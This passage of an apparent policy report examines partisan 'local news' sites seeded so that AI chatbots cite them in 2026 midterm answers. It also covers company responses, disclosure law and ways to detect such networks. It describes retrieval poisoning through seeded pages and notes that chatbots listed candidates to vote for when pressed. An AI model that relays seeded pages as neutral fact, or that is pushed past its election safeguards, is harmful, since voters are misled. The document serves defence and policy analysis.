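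Even a good list would make mistakes. NewsGuard's 2024 count was 1,265 partisan sites posing as local news and 1,213 real local newspapers. A screening program that caught 90 percent of the first group and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the second would remove about 1,140 fakes and 24 newspapers. Some of those 24 might be the only reliable source for their town, so removing them would create a data void. Publishing the reasons for each listing and answering appeals within days would limit the damage, but an appeal would do little for a small paper wrongly excluded in the last week of a campaign.

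### Official sources

In 2026 the companies put most of their public effort into supplying correct information on how to vote. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used data from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles registration deadlines, polling places and identification rules with state and local officials. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) argues that reliable answers depend on the data behind the tools. Democracy Works benefits from this argument because it supplies such data, but the approach has an advantage, since a seeded page can't influence a deadline that a chatbot looks up in a database.

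The database is much less useful for questions about candidates. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) found that most of the 8 percent of adults who used chatbots for election information had asked about candidates or issues. Democracy Works can tell a voter which election is coming, but it has no official answer when a voter asks which candidate is better on affordability. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenAI and Democracy Works Partnership* also reports that the data covers only jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. That leaves out many of the small towns where a few pages could dominate the available information.

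Chatbots also have to use the election information they are given. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI tools directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for a Missouri voter, and Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. Some of the Post's test answers may predate the partnerships, since the Post began testing in September and OpenAI announced on 20 October that its Democracy Works data was live.

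In April, Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when people asked about the midterms, and two of its models searched 92 and 95 percent of the time on more than 600 prompts. Searching protects voters from outdated training data, but these rates don't measure the quality of the pages Claude finds, and a chatbot that searches more often has more chances to find seeded pages. In October, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th District, the Beacon's territory, that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

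A company could go further and answer questions about candidates only from established publishers. Someone building a partisan website would then have to get their content onto one of those publishers' sites, for example by editing Wikipedia or paying for a sponsored article. Perplexity's 2024 election hub relied on a short list of verified sources, and Democracy Works reports that the hub drew nearly four million page views in two days.

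Small newsrooms could lose readers under such a system, especially if "established" came to mean "has a contract with the AI company". On 1 November 2024, a writer for Poynter (2024), a journalism organisation, looked at the first 100 links in a set of ChatGPT searches. Only 32 went to publishers without an OpenAI deal, including Wikipedia and the presidential candidates' own sites. One person's searches on one day are weak evidence about ChatGPT in 2026, but they illustrate the risk.

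### Warnings and refusals

Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots should tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Counting links would not be enough, because one builder can supply several. A better count would group pages by owner. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of retrieved pages that belong to owner i, the effective number of sources is

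N = 1 / Σ p<sub>i</sub>²

Five pages from five owners give N = 5. If one network owns four of the pages and a campaign owns the fifth, N is 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. The chatbot could then say that four of the five pages it found came from the same owner.

To make the calculation, the company has to know who owns each site. The American sites were easy to link because they were registered within minutes of one another, but the next builder can spread the registrations over several months and companies. A real newspaper that is the only outlet covering a council would also trigger the warning. That seems acceptable, since the warning would be true and the chatbot could add that the paper has published for 40 years under a named editor.

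The position of a warning matters too. In the Post's tests, disclaimers often appeared below long, partly wrong answers. Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that disclaimers have limited effect because people aren't going to official sources to check. ChatGPT and Claude add separate links to trusted sites below many election answers, which he considered a step in the right direction.

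Chatbots can also decline to recommend candidates, which Brazil requires by law. American companies make looser commitments. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is objective by default, and Anthropic scores its models on whether they treat prompts from across the political spectrum with equal care. Two of those models scored 95 and 96 percent in April. But a chatbot can be even-handed in tone and still favour a candidate if all the pages it retrieves favour that candidate. A test for this would have to supply slanted pages along with the question.

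Refusals to recommend candidates are also easy to get around. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR tested five chatbots before the midterms, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pressed. A rule against recommendations also may not cover comparisons that seeded pages state as fact, such as the claim that a candidate has the most detailed plan. Chatbots would handle such claims better by attributing them than by refusing to answer. "The Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with no named owner, says McCann's plan is the most detailed" gives the voter a reason to doubt the claim. Attribution would also let a chatbot report a real newspaper's endorsement as that newspaper's opinion.

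### What the companies did in 2026

| Company | What it offered voters | Response over the named sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data; Associated Press vote counts | Cited the Ballot Brief less after the Post's enquiry; still cited the Beacon after NPR's |
| Google | Official data, including Democracy Works; Associated Press results | Said it had acted against the fake local news sites |
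| Microsoft | Safeguards announced in September | Said it was looking into Copilot's reliance on the Ballot Brief |
| Anthropic | Links to Democracy Works' TurboVote; later, its data in Claude's answers | Did not explain why Claude had started citing the Ballot Brief |
| Perplexity | No known 2026 counterpart to its 2024 hub | Declined to comment on the Post's tests |
| Amazon | Answers meant to draw on established sources | Paused Alexa's voter guides |

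Amazon took the most drastic step by pausing the guides, which removed the errors along with any help the guides had given. A company whose main product is a chatbot would find a similar pause harder.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's policies barely address pages that other people build for chatbots to find. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) promises that Google will detect coordinated influence operations and says that the company requires "paid for by" labels on election advertisements. OpenAI bans political advertisements from ChatGPT. Neither advertising rule covers pages built for chatbots, because nobody pays Google or OpenAI to include them in answers. Microsoft came closer to describing the problem in a post that Brandt quotes, where it acknowledged that election information can be "incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

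### Whether a page for machines is an advertisement

American law on political advertising mostly concerns payment and placement. Under Federal Election Commission (FEC) rules, which cover elections for Congress and president, an online message is a "public communication" if someone pays to place it on another person's website, app or advertising platform. A public communication that urges people to elect or defeat a candidate must state who paid for it. A page on the builder's own site isn't a public communication, even if a chatbot visits it, because no one has paid for the placement.

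The same text can need a label in one place but not in another. Consultants who pitched to Mike Minogue's campaign proposed paying for placements on sites that chatbots already cite. In a federal race, such a placement would probably need a label if it urged a vote for the candidate, but an anonymous volunteer could publish the same text on a fake newspaper site without one.

FEC rules require political committees to put disclaimers on their public websites but exempt most unpaid online activity by individuals, including what they spend on a domain. The disclaimers missing from the American network were probably required if a super PAC built it, but probably not if an unpaid volunteer did. A regulator has to identify the builder to know whether the network broke the rules.

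These websites can also cost too little to trigger disclosure rules. Anyone other than a political committee must report independent spending on a federal election once it passes $250, but two domains for one candidate cost about $27 a year. City council and judicial races fall under state law, which sets different thresholds. Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, for example, applies only to spending above $50,000 in statewide campaigns and $25,000 in others.

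Federal law also exempts news stories, commentary and editorials from the spending rules. The FEC first asks whether the publisher is a press entity. It then asks whether a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the publisher, and whether the publisher is acting as the press normally does.

CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) shows how hard it is to answer these questions from outside. Star Spangled Media owned the Morning Mirror, a supposed local news site that spent $88,938 on 90 advertisements, each promoting a single Democratic candidate for a state legislature. The company asked Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission to confirm that the press exemption in state law covered it. The commission accepted that the site was a news entity and, on the company's word, that no party, committee or candidate controlled it. But the site had published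 so little, and revealed so little about its editing, that the commission could not confirm the exemption, though it did not rule against the company either.

CJR had better evidence than the commission. The advertisements covered 34 districts, 29 of which were on a target list from Forward Majority, a Democratic super PAC. Some image files had names beginning "FwdMaj". Of 53 draft advertisements with matching articles, 46 were older than the articles they promoted, whereas a newspaper normally writes a story before advertising it. None of this proves that Forward Majority controlled the site, and the group did not respond to CJR. All of this evidence came from the advertising, and a site written for chatbots may not leave any because it doesn't need to advertise.

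New AI legislation may also miss these pages. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill against deceptive AI-made audio and visual media about federal candidates, so it would cover a fake video of James Talarico but not a written page calling a candidate the stronger choice.

Congress or a state could require any site that exists mainly to promote candidates to say so in its main text, so that a chatbot would receive the notice with the article. Such a law would face a serious free-speech objection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that officials had used to fine Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Anonymity can protect someone with unpopular opinions from an employer or a neighbour, and a volunteer's website is similar to a leaflet in some ways.

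Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that the rules don't restrict what a site can say. Eight of nine justices upheld disclaimer and disclosure rules for political advertisements in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). People who took McIntyre's leaflet could also see that it was unsigned, while the Beacon's name and design suggested a newsroom. A narrow law could be consistent with both decisions if it required the site to state its purpose, such as "This site supports Sean McCann," but not the builder's name. That statement would tell voters most of what matters.

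Any such law should place the duty on the site's builder. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for several newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law requiring online publishers to post and keep records about the political ads they carried. Honest publishers would also need protection from officials who might use a test of "real" journalism against critical papers. The Arizona commission's questions about editorial process were reasonable, but a two-person newsroom that reprints candidates' press releases might struggle to answer them.

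Foreign clients are easier to handle because their agents must already file the material with the Justice Department. Perplexity's answer left out Clock Tower X's notice, but chatbot companies could check each retrieved domain against those filings and name the foreign government beside the citation. Nobody would have to judge the content, since the agent has already identified the sponsor. An agent could evade the check by not registering, but wilful failure to register is a crime.

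### Finding the next network

VisionHeight and NPR found the American sites by asking chatbots questions and reading the sources, which others could do routinely. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard's audits rely on people who verify each source, trace claims to their origin and test chatbots during breaking news. These methods are slower than automatic scoring, but a person can notice, for example, that a newspaper writes about only one man.

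A programme of this kind is affordable for the larger races. If a seeded site appears in a share p of answers about a race, the number of answers needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a site appears in one answer out of 20, n is 59. Covering all 435 House districts would take about 25,700 answers per chatbot, compared with the 18,263 that the Latvian study collected from four services. The calculation assumes that answers vary independently, and testers would need several differently worded questions for each race. There are too many local contests to test them all, so testers would have to sample them.

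Public testing can also mislead if companies correct only the answers to the testers' questions. The drop in ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief, for example, may reflect a general improvement or a fix for one site. Testers could publish some questions so that others can repeat the work, and keep the rest private to check whether improvements extend to questions the companies haven't seen.

AI companies could find new networks sooner than any outsider, because they know which sites their chatbots cite. A weekly public list of the domains most cited in election answers, with the date each first appeared, would have drawn attention to the Wolverine State Report without revealing anything about users. However, the people building these networks could also use the list to see which of their sites were working. Publishing it a few days late would make it less useful to them, but also to the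 people trying to catch them.

When one AI company finds a network of these websites, sharing a list of the linked domains would let the others act the same day. Security companies already exchange lists of addresses used for fraud. But sharing also spreads errors, and a newspaper wrongly listed once could disappear from every major chatbot. Each company should therefore receive the evidence, such as registration times and shared account numbers, and make its own decision.

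Removing bad pages does not answer the voter's question. Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, argues that unreliable sites are often the only news that AI models can reach. Crovitz runs NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, but the pattern of Pravda citations reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* supports the argument. Werdmuller asks whether newsrooms should publish open, validated election information, or whether they would inevitably lose to people with more money.

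Local newsrooms can respond to seeded pages without publishing as many. A reporter could send every council candidate the same ten questions and publish the replies on one free page, much as the League of Women Voters does in its Vote411 guide. The page would match a voter's question about housing as well as a seeded page does, and would give the model each candidate's position. Someone building seeded sites could add more pages, but could not easily remove an opponent's answers from the newsroom's page.

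A newspaper's election coverage helps only if chatbots can read it, and someone has to pay for the reporting. Many newspapers block AI crawlers because they don't want to give their work away. A paper could use robots.txt to open only its election folder to them, and AI companies could pay small papers for those pages, as they already pay some large publishers.
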